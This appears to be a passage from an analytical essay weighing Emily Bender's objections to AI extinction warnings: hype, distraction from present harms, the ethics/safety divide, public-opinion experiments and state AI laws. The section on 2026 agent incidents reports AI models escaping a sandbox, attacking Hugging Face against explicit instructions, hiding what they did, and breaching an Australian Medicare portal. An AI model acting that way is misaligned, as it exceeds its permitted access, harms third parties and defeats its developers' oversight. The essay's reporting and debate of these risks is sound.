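Bender's broadest objection is that warnings about powerful AI help to sell it. In April 2026 she told the BBC that such warnings were "just part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" (quoted in Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). The BBC's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* also reported that tech leaders said they were only warning people about an inevitable future and that safety was a top priority.

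Bender and Hanna had already argued in *The AI Con* that such talk flatters AI's builders. Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their work is "maximally important and demands unprecedented investment".

There is some evidence that companies make their products sound scarier than they are. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it published a system card, a document describing the model's training and failures. The card included a story about the model getting a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out of websites. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) points out that OpenAI left out the prompts and interventions from people. Companies publish system cards voluntarily, though the cards look like legally required safety disclosures.

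The pause letter is a poor example of such advertising. Bengio and Russell are professors, many other signatories also had no AI product to sell, and they were asking the companies to stop work on their next product. Some signatories did have a commercial interest. Emad Mostaque ran Stability AI, which makes image generators, and Musk had registered a company called X.AI on March 9. PC Gamer reported that Musk's foundation was also FLI's largest listed donor in 2021, when it gave about €3.5 million. But these signatories stood to gain from delaying OpenAI. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* argued that a pause on anything above GPT-4 would give other companies time to catch up. Tegmark called this suspicion "quite hilarious" and said that Musk had no role in drafting the letter. Even if the suspicion is correct, trying to hold OpenAI back is hard to reconcile with trying to promote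 its product.

Bender's charge is more plausible for the one-sentence statement of May 2023, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, as Goudarzi (2023) reported, and it did not commit their companies to any specific action. Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor, also signed it.

One version of the charge does not depend on anyone's motives. Narayanan and Kapoor called the pause letter "criti-hype", meaning criticism that repeats the seller's own claims, because it cited OpenAI's GPT-4 paper as evidence that AI was becoming human-competitive. Sincere critics can accidentally advertise a product this way. In *Deconstructing AI Hype*, Green (2026) goes further and argues that hype is a problem because it helps the industry gain money and power, rather than because it misdescribes AI.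 That may be true, but then calling a warning "hype" gives no reason to disbelieve it.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2023 the argument about losing control of AI was mostly about systems that did not exist yet. Mitchell was chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, when she signed the joint statement. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #78*, OpenAI revealed that its models had carried out the attack. The newsletter also reported that Anthropic's models had escaped internal testing.

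Foreign Policy's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) describes how the attack on Hugging Face began. OpenAI was testing two models on a benchmark that measures how well they turn security flaws into working attacks. It ran them in a sandbox, a closed environment without internet access, but left off the safety filters that would have kept them from attacking anything. The models broke out of the sandbox. According to Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, they had explicit instructions not to use the web, and they tried to hide what they had done.

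In June another OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare portal while working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). The agent opened both public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal held non-sensitive statistics, such as spending figures, and that investigators did not yet believe the agent had reached personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). He made the breach public only in September. Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026) reported that officials were furious that OpenAI had taken months to disclose it.

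These incidents are real cases of loss of control, if the term means that a system does what its developers forbade and failed to prevent. They fall far short of an unstoppable disaster. Hugging Face noticed the attack, and the known damage in Australia was small. But they make the larger danger easier to take seriously, because developers are giving more capable agents more to do before learning how to make the current ones follow instructions.

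Bender has not accepted this. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) published *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* on September 17, a week before the Medicare breach became public. They recommended Eryk Salvaggio's essay "Models Don't Go Rogue", which they said dispels the idea that OpenAI's models "escaped containment". They also quoted the verdict in *The AI Con* that evidence for the doom scenarios is thin or "even nonexistent".

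A program can find a way out of a sandbox without having a mind or wanting freedom, though the word "escaped" suggests otherwise. AI Safety Newsletter reported that OpenAI's models got out in an attempt to cheat. In 2023 Bender answered the fear of uncontrollable AI by denying that anyone was building a digital mind. She may still be right about that, but the fear no longer depends on anyone building one.

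### Negligence and the calls for a slowdown

Critics make a stronger reply when they point to corporate negligence. In a Wired interview that Moskovitz (2026) quoted, Gebru asked, "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" When a bridge collapses, she said, people ask who built it to be so flimsy, not whether the bridge was ethical.

Much of what happened supports her. OpenAI chose to run the test without safety filters, and the company, not the agent, kept the Australian government waiting. In NYU's *What Went Wrong*, the computer scientist Justin Cappos said that competition gives companies little incentive to adopt safety controls on their own. AI safety experts faulted OpenAI too. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, Nolan (2026) reported their view that the company might already have passed its own internal red lines.

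However, Cappos also explained the breakout by saying that models will pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless someone has explicitly trained them otherwise. Many AI safety researchers have long feared this. A bridge has no goals, and engineers know how to build one that stays up, but developers cannot yet reliably predict how an agent will go about a new task. A company can be negligent by releasing or testing a system it does not know how to control.

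The calls for a slowdown are another problem for the advertising theory. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government to back work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed him, according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed giving the government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

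Some of the people warning about AI have nothing to sell. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit over fears that AI would wipe out humanity. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) complained that Coxon gave little detail about how this might happen. That complaint is reasonable, but Coxon's resignation is hard to explain as an attempt to promote Anthropic. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. Phillips defended Sanders in Jacobin, the left-wing magazine that also published Seymour's attack on doomsaying.

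Lab leaders, by contrast, do have something to sell. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. That day, in KIRO 7's *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026), Bender worried that the new money could help the industry influence officials and steer regulation toward hypothetical dangers. Amodei opposes a general pause, and large companies can usually afford to comply with new rules more easily than small ones. Gebru said in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of its own regulation. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the same term for Amodei's November plan. If Gebru and Sacks are right, governments should be wary of letting lab leaders draft the rules, but governments would still need rules for agents that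 ignore their instructions.

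## Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Even if Bender is wrong about why people warn of extinction, and the warnings are sincere, they might still use up time and money that would otherwise help people whom AI is already hurting. Bender and Hanna made this distraction argument in an August 2023 Scientific American opinion piece, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The magazine reprinted it the following February as "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction".

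They begin with wrongful arrests, expanding surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. They then add discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care, hate speech and misinformation in languages other than English, and management software that cheats workers of wages. They also object that companies make the products by taking artists' and authors' work without paying and by paying contractors low wages to label disturbing material.

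In their view, AI companies benefit when regulators worry about extinction rather than present harms. They cite the one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023 and the "toothless" voluntary commitments that executives made to President Biden that summer. They argue that corporate labs justify talk of extinction with "pseudoscientific research reports". Their examples are Microsoft's "Sparks" paper and OpenAI's reports on GPT-4, whose claims nobody could test because OpenAI would not describe its training data. They want policy to rest on peer-reviewed research, including social science, on what happens when institutions hand authority to automated systems. One result they mention is heavier policing of Black and Indigenous families.

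Most of the article argues that the present harms are real, which many people who fear extinction accept. Hinton, who considers extinction the more serious threat, has said that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently". Bender and Hanna give much less evidence that talk of extinction makes these harms harder to fix. Their main example from government is the voluntary commitments, but Biden's executive order that October covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job displacement.

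### The argument in premises

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt the distraction argument from a Nature editorial, remarks by Gebru and other sources. They do not attribute their version to any one critic. It goes like this:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects:
   - hype and investment increase;
   - tech executives dominate the policy debate while asking to regulate themselves;
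   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - political leaders focus their legislative proposals on possible future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from addressing those harms.

For each effect, they asked whether it was happening, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI had grown nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear of extinction. They also pointed out that extra money could pay for work on either kind of risk. They agreed that tech executives were prominent in the debate, but attributed this to the power and resources executives already had. Executives in other industries, such as tobacco, have usually played down the dangers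 of their products.

They found little sign that companies talk mainly about the future. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, the company's chief executive called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. As for politicians, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

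Swoboda and colleagues concluded that the argument's claims are "largely unsupported" but accepted that some trade-offs are possible. For example, someone worried about present harms may want developers to remove biased and toxic text from training data, while someone worried about extinction may think this does nothing about the larger danger. Risto Uuk, one of the authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. That is a reason to check their examples, and they give few political ones.

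They also acknowledged that the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit emphasized existential risk. They considered this normal for an international meeting, just as climate summits prioritize global warming over habitat loss. But a summit has limited seats and time, so Bender's worry about who gets heard is especially plausible there.

Their version of the argument also requires more than Bender needs, since she would have a case if only one of the four effects were real and did serious damage. And it leaves out her belief that the extinction risk is imaginary. If she is right, money spent on that risk is wasted even if none of it would otherwise have gone to present harms.

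### What headlines do to readers

The distraction argument implies a testable prediction about the public. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) cite the Scientific American article and report three experiments whose hypotheses they registered in advance. They recruited 10,800 people online: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

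Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the tone would be the same across groups. By the final study, they were asking how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

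Participants, even those who had just read about catastrophe, thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones and considered the present harms more likely. Participants rated the impact of the two about equally. This is odd, because existential harm could mean the end of humanity, and it may mean that people do not take such questions literally.

The catastrophe headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 points in Study 3. Ratings of its capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in Study 1 and by a smaller amount in Study 3 that could be due to chance.

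One result favors Bender. In Study 2, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested, the P value was 0.051, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Study 3 did not reproduce the drop. Ratings were an estimated 0.11 points higher, and the unadjusted P value implies a 95 percent interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42. However, half of the people in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American, so the effect may differ between the countries.

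This is close to the kind of research Bender and Hanna asked for. Two political scientists at a public university did it, a journal published it, and anyone can download the data. Arvind Narayanan, whose critique of the pause letter resembled Bender's, responded to the paper that he had been wrong about the distraction argument, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier.

But Bender's worry is mostly about policy makers, funders and the experts they listen to, and the experiments didn't test those groups specifically. Reading five headlines is also not much like following the news for a year. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, makes a similar distinction. The experiments are evidence against distraction in individual readers, but they don't show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory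 attention. Narayanan thinks the distraction argument fails for institutions too. He said that campaigners for AI ethics and AI safety had often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's executive order, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

### Laws and money

Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, explained why more resources for AI safety need not mean fewer for AI ethics. If the total is fixed, AI ethics loses every dollar that AI safety gains. But alarm about extinction may make people care more about AI in general, which would increase the total. AI ethics would then gain resources too, provided the total grew by more than the amount going to AI safety did.

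Evidence from 2023 suggests that total attention and resources grew. Häggström, a mathematician who says he sympathizes more with the safety side, reported that attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially in the months after the two open letters on AI risk. Swoboda and colleagues add that Google searches related to AI ethics grew or held steady and that AI ethics organizations kept getting funding. In August 2023, for instance, the Ford Foundation gave $1.1 million to the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna works. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

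These figures rule out a sudden collapse. They are weaker evidence about cause and effect, because ChatGPT was drawing attention to everything connected with AI and foundations often plan grants months ahead. Nobody knows what the ethics groups would have received without the open letters. The figures are also three years old, so they would not show a slow shift in funders' priorities.

American states enacted 144 AI laws in 2025, according to *2025 State of State AI Policy*, a review by the tracking service MultiState.ai. Of these, 67 dealt with deepfakes, and only two, in California and New York, were general safety laws for developers of the most advanced models.

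*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) counts another 109 state AI laws enacted by July 1, 2026. Fourteen regulate companion chatbots, and at least six restrict how health insurers use AI. States also passed 28 laws on data centers, some of which protect customers from higher electricity bills or limit where the centers can get water. Illinois was the only state close to adopting a new frontier safety law. There is little sign in these laws that talk of extinction has distracted state legislators from present harms.

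A simple count of laws can mislead, though, because a narrow ban on one kind of deepfake counts as much as a broad civil rights law. Babwah Brennen also reports the "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination. Colorado passed such a law in 2024 but later greatly reduced its scope. Discrimination is one of the main harms in Bender and Hanna's article, so they have reason to be alarmed.

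But Babwah Brennen does not blame talk of extinction for this. He suggests that federal pressure may have influenced which subjects states took up. In December 2025, President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws that were not "minimally burdensome". The order said the federal government should leave some subjects to the states, including child safety and data centers, and states have been active on both. The Trump administration has also opposed state laws on frontier models, so people who want protection from biased software face some of the same opposition as people who want protection from runaway agents.

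Some of Bender's concerns do get little attention in official documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to rate about 1,000 AI governance documents, most of them from the US federal government, on their coverage of different risks. Security, privacy and transparency were among the most common subjects. Environmental harm and the concentration of power, both of which Bender has warned about for years, were among the least common. AI welfare and the risks of many AI agents interacting were also rarely covered, so more speculative subjects do not seem to have displaced Bender's concerns. The researchers found that the model tended to overrate how well documents covered a risk.

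### The "schism" and the two labels

The distraction argument treats AI ethics and AI safety as rivals, and people often describe them as two sides of a split. Bender rejected that description in her July 2023 Medium post, "Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical". *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024), a guide to the quarrel, cites the post for the claims that the concerns of AI safety are rooted in eugenics and contain nothing of value. It also quotes the post's explanation that elites focus on extinction because they are unlikely to suffer harm from AI "unless everyone else on the planet does first".

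A schism is a split in something that was once whole, so the title is right if taken literally. According to Bristow and colleagues, AI ethics grew out of research on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science. AI safety goes back to mid-twentieth-century problems in control theory, and many people now in it belong to a community formed around existential risk. In many cases the two groups have never had much to do with each other.

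The remark about elites is less convincing. It may explain why a rich person overlooks wrongful arrests, but it isn't evidence about whether AI could kill everyone, including the people Bender wants to protect.

Bristow and colleagues consider the labels "safety" and "ethics" both misleading. Reserving "safety" for human extinction implies that a biased policing system is not a safety problem for the people it targets. The label "ethics" is misleading because protecting future people is also an ethical question. They add that there are more than two camps, and that many people hold combinations of views that fit neither stereotype.

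Studies of published research offer evidence both for and against a divide between AI safety and AI ethics. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined 6,442 papers from major conferences and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field, which they call a schism. Yet by their own keyword test, 51 percent of researchers with at least two papers had worked on both subjects. Matching keywords is a crude test, but the result suggests that the divide is weaker than "schism" implies.

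Open hostility is rare in the research literature. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to sort 3,555 AI ethics and AI safety papers by how they treated the other field, and checked a sample by hand. About 95 percent did not engage with the other field in any depth, and only 32 papers set out to discredit it. AI ethics papers were more than four times as likely as AI safety papers to do so, but both shares were tiny (1.48 and 0.34 percent). Häggström found that demands to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, though he had expected each side to accuse the other of stealing attention. The imbalance is understandable, because someone who fears extinction can easily believe that bias is real, while people who think a danger is imaginary have a reason to want others to stop talking about it.

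Researchers in the two fields may do more harm by ignoring each other than by arguing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both fields study poor transparency, weak governance and tests whose answers have leaked into the training data. Bender has complained about the last problem for years, and AI safety researchers need to solve it too, because they can't tell from a contaminated test whether a model is dangerous.

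Bristow and colleagues think one of the deepest disagreements is about how likely AI is to escape human control. Many people in AI safety expect this to become possible if the technology keeps improving, while many in AI ethics put the chance near zero for the foreseeable future. The disagreement affects nearly everything else, including how to divide a budget and whether to assume the other side is sincere.

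The philosopher Huw Price argues that the two sides should not have to meet the same standard of proof. In *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), he criticized the Nature editorial for dismissing existential risk. He argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we take it seriously. If we will tolerate an expected loss of T, and a disaster would cause a loss of L, the highest acceptable probability is T/L. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price offers that rate as a very rough upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could end the species. Anyone who wants to dismiss the danger would have to be extremely confident that the risk is below that limit.

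One objection is that such a low bar would justify investigating any disaster someone can imagine. Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny, and that leading scientists in the field are among those raising the concern. Bender is right that these estimates are rough, but confidence that the risk is negligible needs support too. Still, Price's principle shows only that governments should look into the danger, not how much of a budget they should spend on it when they already know that people are being harmed in other ways.

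Some measures would help whichever side is right about the odds of extinction. The Illinois bill would require frontier developers to pay for annual outside audits, and Bender has long wanted outsiders to be able to inspect these systems. Connecticut adopted one provision from the California and New York safety laws, which protects whistleblowers at frontier AI companies. Gebru and Mitchell, whose jobs at Google ended during the dispute over the Stochastic Parrots paper, would probably see the value of that protection.
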